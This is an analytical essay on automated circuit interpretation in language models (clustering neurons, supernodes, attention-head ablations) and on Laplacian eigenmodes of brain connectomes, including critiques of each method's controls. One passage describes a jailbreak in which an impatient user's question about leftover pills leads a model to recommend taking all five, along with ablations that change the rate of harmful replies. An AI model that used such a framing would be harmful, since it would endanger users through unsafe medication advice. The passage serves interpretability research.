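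The usual estimate of a unit's contribution to an output multiplies the unit's activation by a gradient. If the output is 3a + 2b, with a = 2 and b = 5, the gradients are 3 and 2, so a contributes 6 and b contributes 10, which add up to the output of 16. A transformer isn't linear, so Arora and colleagues build a linear stand-in for each prompt. They replace every nonlinear function with multiplication by the factor it applied on that prompt, and they hold the attention weights fixed. They keep the MLP neurons whose contribution to the five highest logits exceeds 0.5 per cent of the total. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another.

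Such graphs are large, with 600 to 5,000 nodes in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025). Researchers therefore merge nodes that seem to play the same role into supernodes. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one supernode might hold all the nodes related to Texas and another all the nodes that promote the names of capitals. Grouping the nodes by hand takes one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

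### Clustering neurons by their sources and effects

Arora and colleagues' system, ADAG, automates the grouping. Its edges, introduced in the first section, depend on how much each token is estimated to contribute to a neuron (the input profile) and how much the neuron is estimated to contribute to the top logits (the output profile). A profile of the whole prompt captures more than the usual method, which is to look at the words around the activation in the texts that activate a neuron most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the eight preceding tokens accounted for a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

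Let a be the cosine similarity between two neurons' input profiles on a prompt, and c the similarity between their output profiles. ADAG sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac/(a + c)

If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5, so a pair scores high only if both its sources and its effects are similar. The edge weight is this similarity averaged over the prompts on which both neurons are in the circuit. A pair that shares only one prompt can therefore get as heavy an edge as a pair that behaves alike on every prompt.

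ADAG then applies normalised spectral clustering, with the number of clusters k set by hand. Arora and colleagues compared it with other methods on a set of capitals questions, using three measures:

- **Silhouette.** If s is a neuron's average distance to its own cluster and t its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is (t − s)/max(s, t). It is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for neurons on the border between two.
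- **Opposing pairs.** This is the share of pairs within clusters whose effects have opposite signs on every logit.
- **Size variation.** This is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean.

With 64 clusters, the results were:

| Method | Silhouette | Opposing pairs | Size variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: normalised Laplacian, harmonic mean | 0.19 | 0.0% | 0.39 |
| Normalised Laplacian, ordinary mean | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.40 |
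| Plain Laplacian, harmonic mean | 0.20 | 11.7% | 3.05 |
| Plain Laplacian, ordinary mean | 0.27 | 5.2% | 2.04 |
| k-means on the joined profiles | 0.02 | 10.3% | 4.16 |
| Spectral clustering, Gaussian kernel on the joined profiles | −0.18 | 22.5% | 7.12 |

The plain Laplacian gave slightly better silhouettes but very uneven clusters. A size variation of 3.05 would result, for example, if one cluster held about 40 per cent of the neurons and the other 63 shared the rest equally. Opposing neurons end up together because setting their similarity to zero only removes the edge between them, and they can still join one large cluster through their other neighbours. The last method in the table also uses spectral clustering and did worst on all three measures, so the choice of edges evidently matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

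A silhouette of 0.19 indicates weak separation, since the average neuron is only about a fifth closer to its own cluster than to the next one. With 16 clusters, the silhouette was 0.07. The measures also favour ADAG, because the silhouette is computed from the same profiles that ADAG clusters, and the harmonic mean was designed to keep opposing neurons apart. The table is a reason to prefer ADAG to k-means for sorting these neurons, but it doesn't establish that they form 64 natural groups, or any particular number. Clustering shuffled profiles would show how high a silhouette the method reaches when there are no groups.

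The final step is to label the clusters. One language model proposes a description, and another tries to predict the cluster's profile from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight hand-assembled groups, machine-written descriptions scored 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while an expert's scored 0.78 and 0.65. The machine's score is the best of 20 attempts, which accounts for some of its advantage. The labels are also not definitive, since the paper's tables call the same cluster "western state capitals" in one place and "Montana capitals" in another.

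### Removing ADAG's clusters

Before any ablation, Llama-3.1-8B answered the Dallas question with "Austin" at a probability of 96.5 per cent. Arora and colleagues then set the neurons of each cluster to zero, one cluster at a time. Two of the results fit the conclusion of earlier manual studies that the model first recalls the state and then its capital. Removing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93 per cent, as if the model had completed only the first step. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 53 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22 and "Atlanta" to 12. Because the two removals impair different steps, they are initial evidence for what psychologists call a double dissociation.

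For 22 of the 25 clusters in this circuit, ablating the cluster changed the probability of "Austin" by less than 2.5 points. These ablations are a rough control, since they show that removing some of the circuit's neurons usually has little effect. Ablating random groups of neurons of the same size as each cluster would be a fairer control.

The result replicates less clearly for Sacramento. Removing the "capital city first token" cluster again made the model name the state, with "California" at 87 per cent. But removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89 per cent, only about 4 points below its level after most other removals. Either the model relies less on this cluster than on the corresponding Texas cluster, or other neurons can serve the same function.

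ADAG's other main test used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to avoid. In the prompt, an impatient user with five leftover pills asks what to take, and the model sometimes recommends all five. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for variants of this prompt and grouped the neurons into 20 clusters. They then removed or doubled a cluster's activations on the original prompt and generated 50 replies each time. With no change to the activations, 28 per cent of the replies were harmful.

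| Cluster label | Neurons | Correlation with harmful replies across prompts | Harmful replies, cluster removed | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

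Removing the first two clusters had the effects their correlations suggest, and these effects were large for so few neurons. Removing the first also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5 to 21 per cent. Removing any of the other three had the opposite effect to the one its correlation suggests. For example, "Medication safety deflection" contributed more on prompts that produced fewer harmful replies, so both its label and its correlation suggest that it protects the user. Yet removing it eliminated the harmful replies. One possible reason is that the cluster helps the model engage with the question at all, which a safe reply also requires. Whatever the reason, a cluster's profile and label did not reliably predict the effect of removing it.

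### Supernodes without spectral clustering

Patel and colleagues group features by their descriptions, ignoring the edges between features, their layers and their positions in the prompt. They use Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A language model, GPT-5 mini, describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the words it promotes. It then sorts the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches and tidies up the result. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 nodes.

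Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions. It picked correctly 81 per cent of the time for machine-made groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67 per cent for human groups and 22 per cent for random groups. This test favours a method that sorts features by description. In a second test, which used the texts themselves, machine and human groups both scored 82 per cent and random groups scored 55 per cent.

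For 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it. So a method without a Laplacian can recover the best-known result of circuit tracing. Patel and colleagues don't compare their groups with ADAG's, so it is unclear which grouping is better.

The grouping method showed a weakness on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact digits and one for the rough size of the result. But on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described any such mechanism. Most were named after a visible token, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet the groups scored 87 per cent on the test with feature descriptions, where chance is 10 per cent. These scores measure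 whether the members of a group resemble each other, and similar features do not necessarily form a step in the computation.

The same pipeline also worked less well on raw MLP neurons, placing only 22 per cent of them in a group, compared with 60 per cent of transcoder features. ADAG's spectral clustering instead assigns every neuron to a cluster, so some of its clusters may consist of neurons with little in common.

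Birardi groups features by how they respond to variations on the prompt. A language model writes roughly five related sentences, such as "The capital city of Delaware is Dover", and the method records where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80 per cent of the sentences is a detector for that word. A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks mainly on function words such as "is" counts as promoting the word that follows. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

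The 2025 version reports that members of these groups had more similar activation patterns than members of clusters based on cosine similarity (0.76 against 0.13). The rules select for consistent patterns, so the method partly guarantees this result. A 2026 revision adds an intervention test, which suppresses the groups for one entity, amplifies the corresponding groups for another, and checks whether the answer changes to match. After a search for the best strength, 43 per cent of swaps between US states succeeded, compared with 0.7 per cent when using the same number of random features in each layer. The rates were 16 and 0 per cent for books, 26 and 8 for products, and 11 and 1 for paintings.

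In three of these four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, although they rarely produced the intended new one. A fall in the probability of the original answer is therefore poor evidence that a group has a specific role. By this standard, ADAG's most convincing removal is the one that changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", because the new answer is also evidence of what the group does.

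Birardi compared the automatic groups with a person's selection of features on one Dallas graph, amplifying features from the graph to try to redirect prompts about 49 other states to "Austin". The person's selection of 22 features succeeded for 38 states, the automatic groups for 40, and the 100 most influential features for 6. The first two methods had more chances to succeed because the test tried seven combinations of their labelled groups for each state. Per attempt, the success rates were 26 per cent for the person's selection, 30 per cent for the automatic groups and 12 per cent for the most influential features.

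The number of groups is also uncertain here. On about 8,000 features, three standard criteria favoured 8, 10 and 13 clusters, while Birardi's rules use four roles.

### Clusters of attention heads

Xu studies attention heads and makes ablation the deciding test. Two of the models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are dense, which means that they use all their weights on every token. The third, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLP blocks, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The procedure is as follows:

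1. Run 2,000 inputs, which are either natural text or synthetic sequences with a pattern to continue.
2. Fit the couplings between heads, which measure whether two heads focus sharply on the same inputs, and apply spectral clustering to their absolute values.
3. Choose k from 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, then choose one cluster to test.
4. Set the outputs of its heads to zero and measure the change in loss, in accuracy and in the correct token's logit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, so lower is better.
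5. Do the same for five random sets of equally many heads, and express the cluster's effect in standard deviations (SD) from their average.

| Test | Heads | Change in loss | Change in loss, random heads | Loss | Accuracy | Correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | +1.8 SD | −2.0 SD | −2.7 SD |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | +2.1 SD | −1.2 SD | −2.1 SD |
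| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | +36.4 SD | −50.6 SD | −50.9 SD |
| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +2.0 SD | −9.9 SD | −52.5 SD |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.6 SD | −0.2 SD | −3.0 SD |

The clusters in the dense models passed all four tests, though Xu calls the synthetic Pythia result weak. In each test, removing the cluster raised the loss more than removing any of the five random sets. A cluster no different from a random set would have a one in six chance of passing each test, so four passes are unlikely to be luck.

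The individual figures are much less precise than they look. With only five controls, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The figure for OLMo on natural text is as high as 36 SD largely because the five controls happened to have very similar effects. Ablation did less damage there than in the synthetic test, where the figure was 1.8 SD.

Depth may matter too. In the two synthetic tests, the random heads came from the same layers as the cluster. On natural text, they apparently came from anywhere in the network, while the clusters lay entirely in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia. If early heads matter more than others on average, ablating any set of them would have a larger effect than ablating heads chosen from the whole network.

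The method also needed supervised labels. An earlier study had classified heads by what they attend to, such as the first token or the previous one. Xu chose the number of clusters, k, that best matched these classes, and then favoured a cluster in which most of the classified heads shared a class. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a typical cluster. Ablating a random set of heads from the same class would be a useful control, because it would separate the effect of the couplings from that of the labels.

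In the synthetic OLMo test, the intact model answered only 20 of 2,000 inputs correctly (1 per cent), and removing the cluster reduced that to 5. The model's loss was 9.5, not far below the 10.8 it would get by assigning equal probability to 50,000 tokens. It is hard to identify the heads that perform a task when the model can barely do it. Still, removing the cluster's five heads, all in the first layer, did as much damage as removing all 16 heads in that layer, so they are at least the ones in that layer that affect the output.

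The clusters also depended on the text. For the same model, clusters from synthetic text and clusters from natural text agreed little better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0 to 0.15, where 1 means identical clusters. A cluster may therefore describe how heads respond to one kind of input rather than a fixed part of the network.

On natural text, clustering the heads of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, recovered almost nothing of the known classes (an index of 0.006). Xu suspected that the router was mixing different patterns, so he sorted the inputs into four types by which experts they used and clustered the heads separately for each type. The best index rose to 0.191. As a null model, he divided the inputs at random ten times, which gave an average of 0.085 and never more than 0.151. The 0.191 was 3.05 standard deviations above that average. But when Xu removed the most isolated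 cluster, the loss fell, and it fell more on the other types of input than on the cluster's own type.

The failure is less surprising given that the 3.05 measures how well the whole clustering matched the known classes, while the ablation tested only one cluster. Only 2 of the 22 heads in that cluster belonged to any of the known classes, so the overall match was little evidence for it.

Xu also found that a head's attention pattern does not always show whether the model depends on that head. Early in OLMo's training, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy by 6.1 SD, even though they did not yet attend to it more than to other tokens. Early in Pythia's training, removing heads that attended strongly to the previous token did no harm.

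### When other components compensate

Removing nine heads from Pythia on natural text lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu concludes that the heads matter and that later layers partly reconstruct what they contributed. The numbers have a simpler explanation. The loss is

log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens) − logit of the correct token

If the correct logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. So the logits of competing tokens fell almost as much as the correct one. Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 52.5 SD figure therefore mostly reflects a shift shared by many tokens, whether or not there was any compensation. The fall in accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent is better evidence that the heads matter.

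Compensation does occur in other cases, and it limits what a single ablation can show. If either of two groups of neurons can supply the name of a state, removing one alone would change nothing, but removing both would make the answer wrong. This could be why removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster had so little effect.

One way to measure compensation is to remove a group while holding all later components at their original outputs, so that they can't respond. If this does more damage than an ordinary ablation, the difference is how much the later components compensate in the ordinary one. Xu did not run this test. Removing groups in pairs can also reveal redundancy, but testing every pair of 64 clusters would take 2,016 ablations.

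Large damage is also ambiguous, because setting a head's output to zero gives later layers an input they may never have received in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another prompt, avoids much of this problem. Birardi's entity swaps require a specific new answer, which general disruption rarely produces.

An improvement after removal also doesn't prove that a group has no function. Xu's criterion is that removing a circuit must make predictions worse. ADAG's cluster that suppresses southern capitals has a recognisable role but would fail this test on the Dallas question, because removing it raised "Austin" to 98.4 per cent. The OLMoE heads might have a role too. On their cluster's own type of input, removing them lowered the correct logit and hardly changed accuracy, but improved the loss. This would happen if the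 heads made the model more confident without making it more accurate, since the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. One could check this by rescaling the logits of the intact and ablated models, each by the factor that minimises its loss, and then comparing the models again.

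## Laplacian modes of the brain's wiring

Neuroscientists apply the same mathematics to the brain, with points on the cortex as nodes, nerve fibres as edges and brain activity as the signal. Two research groups have fitted competing sets of modes to the same recordings and drawn different conclusions. Their dispute is about how to draw the edges and what a good fit can prove, and both questions matter for neural networks too.

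### Connectome harmonics

The connectome is the brain's wiring diagram. Cells in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, have short connections within the sheet and longer ones through the white matter beneath it. Atasoy, Donnelly and Pearson (2016), in *Human brain networks function in connectome-specific harmonic waves*, put both kinds into one graph for each of ten people:

1. Reconstruct the cortical surface from an MRI scan and cover it evenly with points, which become the nodes.
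2. Join each point to its immediate neighbours on the surface.
3. Trace the long fibres with diffusion imaging, which infers their direction from the movement of water, and join the points at their ends.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian.

They named these graph Fourier modes connectome harmonics and compared them with seven resting-state networks, which are sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person lies in the scanner without a task. As a null model, they shuffled each person's long fibres 2,000 times, kept the surface links and recomputed the modes.

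The default mode network, a set of regions more active at rest than during most tasks, had the clearest match. It resembled one mode, around the ninth, more closely than expected from the shuffled wiring, both in each of the ten people (p < 0.05) and in the group average (p < 0.0002). The visual, movement and limbic networks matched only slow modes, while the three networks for attention and control matched modes over a wide range. When the networks were rebuilt from the modes, the error fell sharply within the first 0.1 per cent of modes for several networks and within the first 1.2 per cent for attention and control. That is about 19 and 225 modes on a graph of 18,715 nodes, the size that later studies used.

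Because the surface links stayed the same, the better match in real brains must come from how the long fibres are arranged. The improvement might depend only on the fibres' lengths, regardless of which regions they join. Most fibres are fairly short, and a shuffle that ignores length creates many shortcuts between distant points, which makes the modes less smooth over the cortex.

Atasoy and colleagues also simulated excitation and inhibition spreading over the graph, and found that oscillating patterns built from the modes formed spontaneously. The simulation shows a possible mechanism, but it is weak evidence that the brain works this way. It used the graph's Laplacian to spread the activity, so the patterns were bound to be built from the Laplacian's modes.

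### Projecting recordings onto the modes

Later studies use the modes to describe activity recorded by fMRI. At each moment, the recording is a signal x with one value per point on the cortex. Its component along mode k is ωₖ, the sum of the products of their entries. Luppi, Vohryzek and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness*, define the energy of a mode as ωₖ²λₖ² and add it up within 15 frequency bands. Over all modes, the total is the squared length of Lx, so it is large when points differ a lot from their neighbours. (The Dirichlet energy would use λₖ instead of λₖ².)

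Researchers had predicted from earlier modelling that more inhibition in the brain would shift energy from fast modes to slow ones. Propofol, an anaesthetic that increases inhibition, produced this shift in 15 volunteers at a moderate dose but not under mild sedation. Patients with disorders of consciousness after brain injury showed a similar shift. LSD and low doses of ketamine had the opposite effect.

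Unconscious people usually don't respond to commands either, so the shift might reflect responsiveness rather than awareness. High doses of ketamine can separate the two, because people often stop responding but later report vivid dreams. Van Maldegem, Vohryzek and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness*, analysed eight such volunteers. Their activity moved towards faster modes, as it does with psychedelics. The researchers then measured how well the change aligned with the patterns from the earlier study:

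| Earlier pattern | Alignment (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| LSD | 0.0113 (0.0099 to 0.0127) |
| Low-dose ketamine | 0.0087 (0.0071 to 0.0103) |
| Propofol | −0.0213 (−0.0245 to −0.0181) |
| Brain injury | −0.0205 (−0.0234 to −0.0178) |

The signs fit awareness and not responsiveness, but the group had only eight people. The researchers excluded another five for moving too much, and smaller movements in the remaining eight could have added fine-grained variation to the recordings. The deep-sedation scan always came last, and the evidence of dreaming came from informal phone calls afterwards.

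Luppi and colleagues interpret energy in slow modes as activity that follows the connectome, because strongly connected points have similar values in those modes. They found the same patterns with two other reconstructions of the connectome, one of them based on 985 people. This agreement shows that the measure is robust, but it would also occur if the details of the wiring hardly mattered. A general shift from fine to coarse activity could appear in any set of modes ordered from smooth to rough, including modes that contain no information about long fibres.

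### Modes of cortical shape

Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, tested geometric modes, which are the eigenvectors of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the counterpart of the graph Laplacian for a continuous curved surface. These modes depend only on the shape of the cortex, much as a drum's vibrations depend on the shape of its skin. The theory behind the study treats brain activity as waves that travel through a continuous sheet.

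The researchers compared four sets of modes, each on a surface of 32,492 points per hemisphere:

- **Geometric modes** came from an average cortical surface.
- **Connectome modes** came from surface links and traced fibres. The researchers kept only the strongest fibre connections and gave every link the same weight. The graph had 0.10 per cent of all possible links, or about 32 per point.
- **Denser connectome modes** came from the same data with 1.55 per cent of possible links.
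- **Distance-rule modes** came from a random graph in which the probability of a link between two points falls with distance as exp(−0.12d). With d in millimetres, this is 30 per cent at 10 mm and 0.25 per cent at 50 mm.

The activity data came from 255 people, with 47 maps per person from seven kinds of task, plus recordings at rest. The researchers used the first N modes, with N up to 200, to rebuild each task map and the table of correlations between regions at rest. They averaged the real and rebuilt data within 180 regions per hemisphere, then measured accuracy as the correlation between the two. This averaging removes fine detail, which slow modes can't reproduce, so it raises the accuracy for a given number of modes.

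With 100 geometric modes, the correlation reached about 0.80 for the seven main task maps and the resting data. Geometric modes did best overall, the distance rule was a close second, and connectome modes did worst at both densities. Connectome modes seemed to have an advantage only with fewer than ten modes, where accuracy was low for every set. Pang and colleagues concluded that the shape of the cortex constrains activity more fundamentally than its complex wiring, but added that their findings "cannot rule out a role for complex interregional connectivity".

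They also simulated activity as waves on the cortical surface, using a model with one fitted parameter. It reproduced resting activity as well as or better than a standard model of regions coupled by a connectome, which had four fitted parameters and 15 fixed ones. The spread of the waves corresponds to connections that weaken with distance, so the wave model still assumes connections, but it sets them by a simple rule rather than taking them from a measured wiring diagram.

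The distance-rule graph supports the same conclusion, because it outperformed the measured connectome even though it is random apart from the lengths of its links. Either the particular long-distance fibres add little to the fit, or the researchers measured them badly.

### Rebuilding the connectome

Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024), in *Eigenmodes of the brain*, argue that bad measurement explains the earlier result. They retraced the fibres for the same people and repeated the comparison. Fibre tracing tends to end too many fibres on the ridges of the cortex and too few in its grooves. The new tracing reduced the correlation between a point's curvature and its total connection strength from 0.48 in the original connectome to 0.16. They also kept the connection strengths, which vary over several orders of magnitude, and spread each fibre's ends over nearby points to allow for errors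 in position.

Their measure is the area under the curve of accuracy against number of modes, which is roughly the average accuracy:

| Modes | Activity at rest | Activity during tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original connectome, 0.1% of links, equal weights | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Same, 1% of links | 71.7% | 81.6% |
| New fibre tracing, 1% of links, equal weights | 74.2% | 83.1% |
| New fibre tracing, 10% of links, smoothed, real weights | 74.8% | 84.0% |
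| Geometric modes | 75.5% | 83.1% |

The final connectome modes do about as well as the geometric ones, slightly worse at rest and slightly better during tasks. Mansour L. and colleagues do not claim that the connectome is superior. They describe real weights and the correction for ridges as the most important steps, but keeping more links produced the largest gain, 6.0 of the 9.1 points gained at rest and 3.4 of the 5.8 during tasks. These shares could change if the steps were taken in a different order.

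The reply shows that the original connectome was a poor basis for ranking wiring below geometry, but it doesn't show that the new one is correct. The researchers tried many densities and amounts of smoothing on the same activity data they used for the final comparison. Their methods are standard, but if they chose settings partly by how well the modes fit that data, the connectome had an advantage the geometric modes lacked. Choosing the settings on one group of people and testing on another would remove this doubt.

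The two sets of modes also share much of the same information. Of 200 pairs of geometric and new connectome modes, 62 were more alike than randomly rotated modes would be, compared with 57 for the distance rule. This overlap is unsurprising because nearby points tend to have the strongest connections.

Mansour L. and colleagues tested whether each set of modes adds information of its own by measuring how well one reconstruction predicted the data after accounting for the other. Both added information over most of the range. Connectome modes still did so after they removed all fibres shorter than 64 mm, which make up over 95 per cent of the total. Long fibres therefore seem to explain some activity that shape does not, mainly its broadest patterns, although this contribution is not visible in the total accuracy scores.

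Members of both groups later co-wrote *On Reconstruction of Cortical Functional Maps Using Subject-Specific Geometric and Connectome Eigenmodes* (Olsen, Mansour and colleagues). The study used modes computed separately for each person and found only minor differences in accuracy between the geometric and connectome modes.

Naze, Proix and colleagues (2021) had already suggested, in *Robustness of connectome harmonics*, that the modes depend heavily on short links. They combined a standard cortical surface with 20.7 million fibres traced in 169 people. They then varied the minimum strength for including a fibre connection in the graph, removed fibres by length or at random, and deleted surface links. Both fibre and surface connections affected the exact shape of the modes, but the widespread patterns of the original 2016 study depended crucially on the proportion of local links. This held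 for several surfaces and resolutions.

The rebuilt connectome seems to contradict this, since changing the weight of its surface links made almost no difference. The results probably differ because the two graphs get their short connections from different sources. Naze and colleagues counted only fibres of at least 10 mm, so all shorter links came from the surface. In the rebuilt connectome, more than a fifth of the fibres were shorter than 8 mm, so it already had plenty of local connections. Removing short fibres from it reduced accuracy, especially when the reconstruction used many modes.

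### Modes that do not behave like waves

Sipes, Nagarajan and Raj (2024), in *Integrative, segregative, and degenerate harmonics of the structural connectome*, analysed connectomes from 50 adults, with brain regions as nodes, and repeated the main analysis on 220 others. Many fast modes were sparse, meaning close to zero in most regions. These modes are better described as local contrasts than as the short, brain-wide waves suggested by the comparison with sound and vibration, because a sine wave extends over its whole domain at every frequency.

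In the two-triangle graph of the first section, the mode (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has an eigenvalue of 3 and is zero on four of the six nodes. The mode (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1) has the same eigenvalue, and so does the sum of the two, (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1). When several modes share an eigenvalue, any mixture of them is also a mode, and the one that software returns is arbitrary. If the eigenvalues are close but not equal, a tiny change in the graph can mix the modes thoroughly.

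Sipes and colleagues therefore sort modes by the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues as well as by the eigenvalue itself:

| Group | Eigenvalue | Gap | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrative | Low | Large | Similar across people, stable when noise is added |
| Degenerate | Middle | Small | Different in each person, easily changed |
| Segregative | High | Large | Similar across people, stable when noise is added |

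Finding this pattern required matching the modes between people, because the sparse modes did not line up when numbered by eigenvalue. The study also links the stable groups with sensory networks and the degenerate group with networks for top-down control.

A result about a single slow mode can be meaningful, but a result about a single mode in the middle of the spectrum may depend on noise. Summing the squared components over a wide band is safer, because mixing modes within the band doesn't change the total.

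Attention graphs can have the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose each of n tokens attends only to itself and the first token, and every later token puts the same weight on the first. The graph is then a star. Its fastest mode is proportional to (n − 1, −1, −1, …, −1), so a share (n − 1)/n of its squared length is on the first token. The other modes, except the constant one, all have the same eigenvalue. The high-frequency energy ratio counts the faster half of the modes, so it would split this group at an arbitrary point. Real attention graphs are less regular, but some heads do put most of their weight on the first token. A useful check would be to add a little noise to the attention weights and measure how much the ratio changes.

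### Comparing rival smooth bases

Any full set of modes can reproduce any signal exactly, so accuracy is informative only when the number of modes is small. Even then, a smooth signal is easy to fit. On the two triangles joined by a weak edge of 0.1, the Fiedler vector matches the block signal (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) almost exactly. A chain that joins nodes 1 to 6 in order has no groups, but its Fiedler vector still correlates with the block signal at 0.91, so someone who tried only the chain might well conclude that it was the right graph.

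Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023), in *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, found the same problem in the brain data. They rotated the seven main task maps at random over the cortex, which kept the maps smooth but put the activity in the wrong places. The geometric modes fitted the rotated maps about as well as the real ones, and so did the original connectome modes. Modes from a sphere and from 100 randomly generated bulbous shapes also fitted the real maps about as well as modes from the cortex did. The sphere had the same points and neighbours as the cortical surface but none of its folds, so the good fit doesn't depend on the folds. With two other kinds of random map, the real maps did fit better once the reconstruction included finer modes, which suggests that the slow modes are the least specific. (Researchers have since used geometric modes to generate random maps of matching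 smoothness, as in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*.)

Pang and colleagues had found that their geometric modes did better than a set of ordinary Fourier waves and generalised better to new data than principal components did. They had also used artificial maps to check that smoothing during data processing could not explain the dominance of slow modes. These controls rule out some trivial explanations, but the sphere was a stricter test because it preserves which points are neighbours.

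*Spectral graph model for fMRI* (Raj, Sipes and colleagues, 2024) models activity as spreading along fibres while random noise drives every region equally. The predicted correlations between regions have the same eigenvectors as the connectome's Laplacian, so the components of activity along different modes should be uncorrelated over time. This is a more demanding test than a good fit, because modes that merely happen to be smooth could fit each map well and still fail it.

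Interventions can also distinguish between the explanations. Faskowitz and colleagues point out that damage to white matter can change behaviour and cognition while leaving the shape of the cortex intact. Shape alone can't account for these changes, even if its modes fit healthy activity well. Cutting a fibre tract serves much the same purpose here as ablation in a neural network.

For a language model, the simplest alternative to an attention graph is a chain that links each token to the next, since a token's position in the text is roughly analogous to the position of brain activity on the cortex. In Bao and colleagues' study of number sequences, variation along the text showed much the same pattern as variation on the attention graph, but less clearly, so only the difference in clarity is evidence for the attention links.

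## How smoothing and clustering can create structure

Smooth brain activity fits the modes of a sphere about as well as those of a real cortex, so a good fit is weak evidence for any particular graph. The evidence is even weaker when the analysis smoothed the data. Filtering and clustering can both produce groups from data that contain none, which would violate the fourth premise, that the method did not create the pattern.

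### Smoothed noise

Give every node of a graph an independent random number with mean 0 and variance σ², and call this signal e. The smoothing filter from the first section turns it into

x = (I + aL)⁻¹e

where a is the strength of the smoothing. The covariance matrix of a signal records how much each pair of nodes varies together. For e it is σ²I, since the nodes are independent. The filter is a symmetric matrix, so the covariance of x is

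Cov(x) = (I + aL)⁻¹ σ²I (I + aL)⁻¹ = σ²(I + aL)⁻²

If u is a graph Fourier mode with eigenvalue λ, multiplying it by this covariance matrix only rescales it by σ²/(1 + aλ)². Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and orders them from most variance to least. The principal components of smoothed noise are therefore the graph's Fourier modes, starting with the slowest.

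On the two triangles joined by a weak edge, with a = 10 and σ² = 1, the variances are:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Variance before smoothing | Variance after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast between the triangles | 0.064 | 1 | 0.373 |
| Three modes inside the triangles | 3 | 1 each | 0.001 each |
| Fastest mode | 3.14 | 1 | 0.001 |

Once the overall mean is removed, the contrast between the triangles accounts for 98.9 per cent of the remaining variance, up from 20 per cent in the raw noise. The share is already 78 per cent at a = 1. Correlations are now above 0.99 between nodes in the same triangle and between 0.44 and 0.49 for nodes in different triangles. Clustering the nodes by correlation would therefore produce the two triangles, even though the input had no groups.

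We can expose this artifact with a deliberately wrong graph. If we redraw the triangles so that one joins nodes 1, 3 and 5 and the other joins nodes 2, 4 and 6, then smooth the same noise, 98.9 per cent of the variance falls on the contrast between odd and even nodes. If real activations form equally clear groups on the wrong graph, the filter created those groups. Another control is to run noise through the whole pipeline and compare it with the real data. This comparison works best before the filter, where only 20 per cent of the noise's variance falls on the contrast, so a real difference between the triangles can show up. After the filter, the figure may be near 99 per cent for both noise and real data.

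A smoothness penalty in training is less drastic than this, because the task fixes part of the activity. But many patterns of activity may serve the task equally well, and the penalty then favors the smoother ones.

### Graphs learned from smoothed activity

Graph Spectral Regularization can learn its graph by alternating between smoothing the neurons' activations and rebuilding the graph from them. A small model shows when such a loop can sustain groups by itself.

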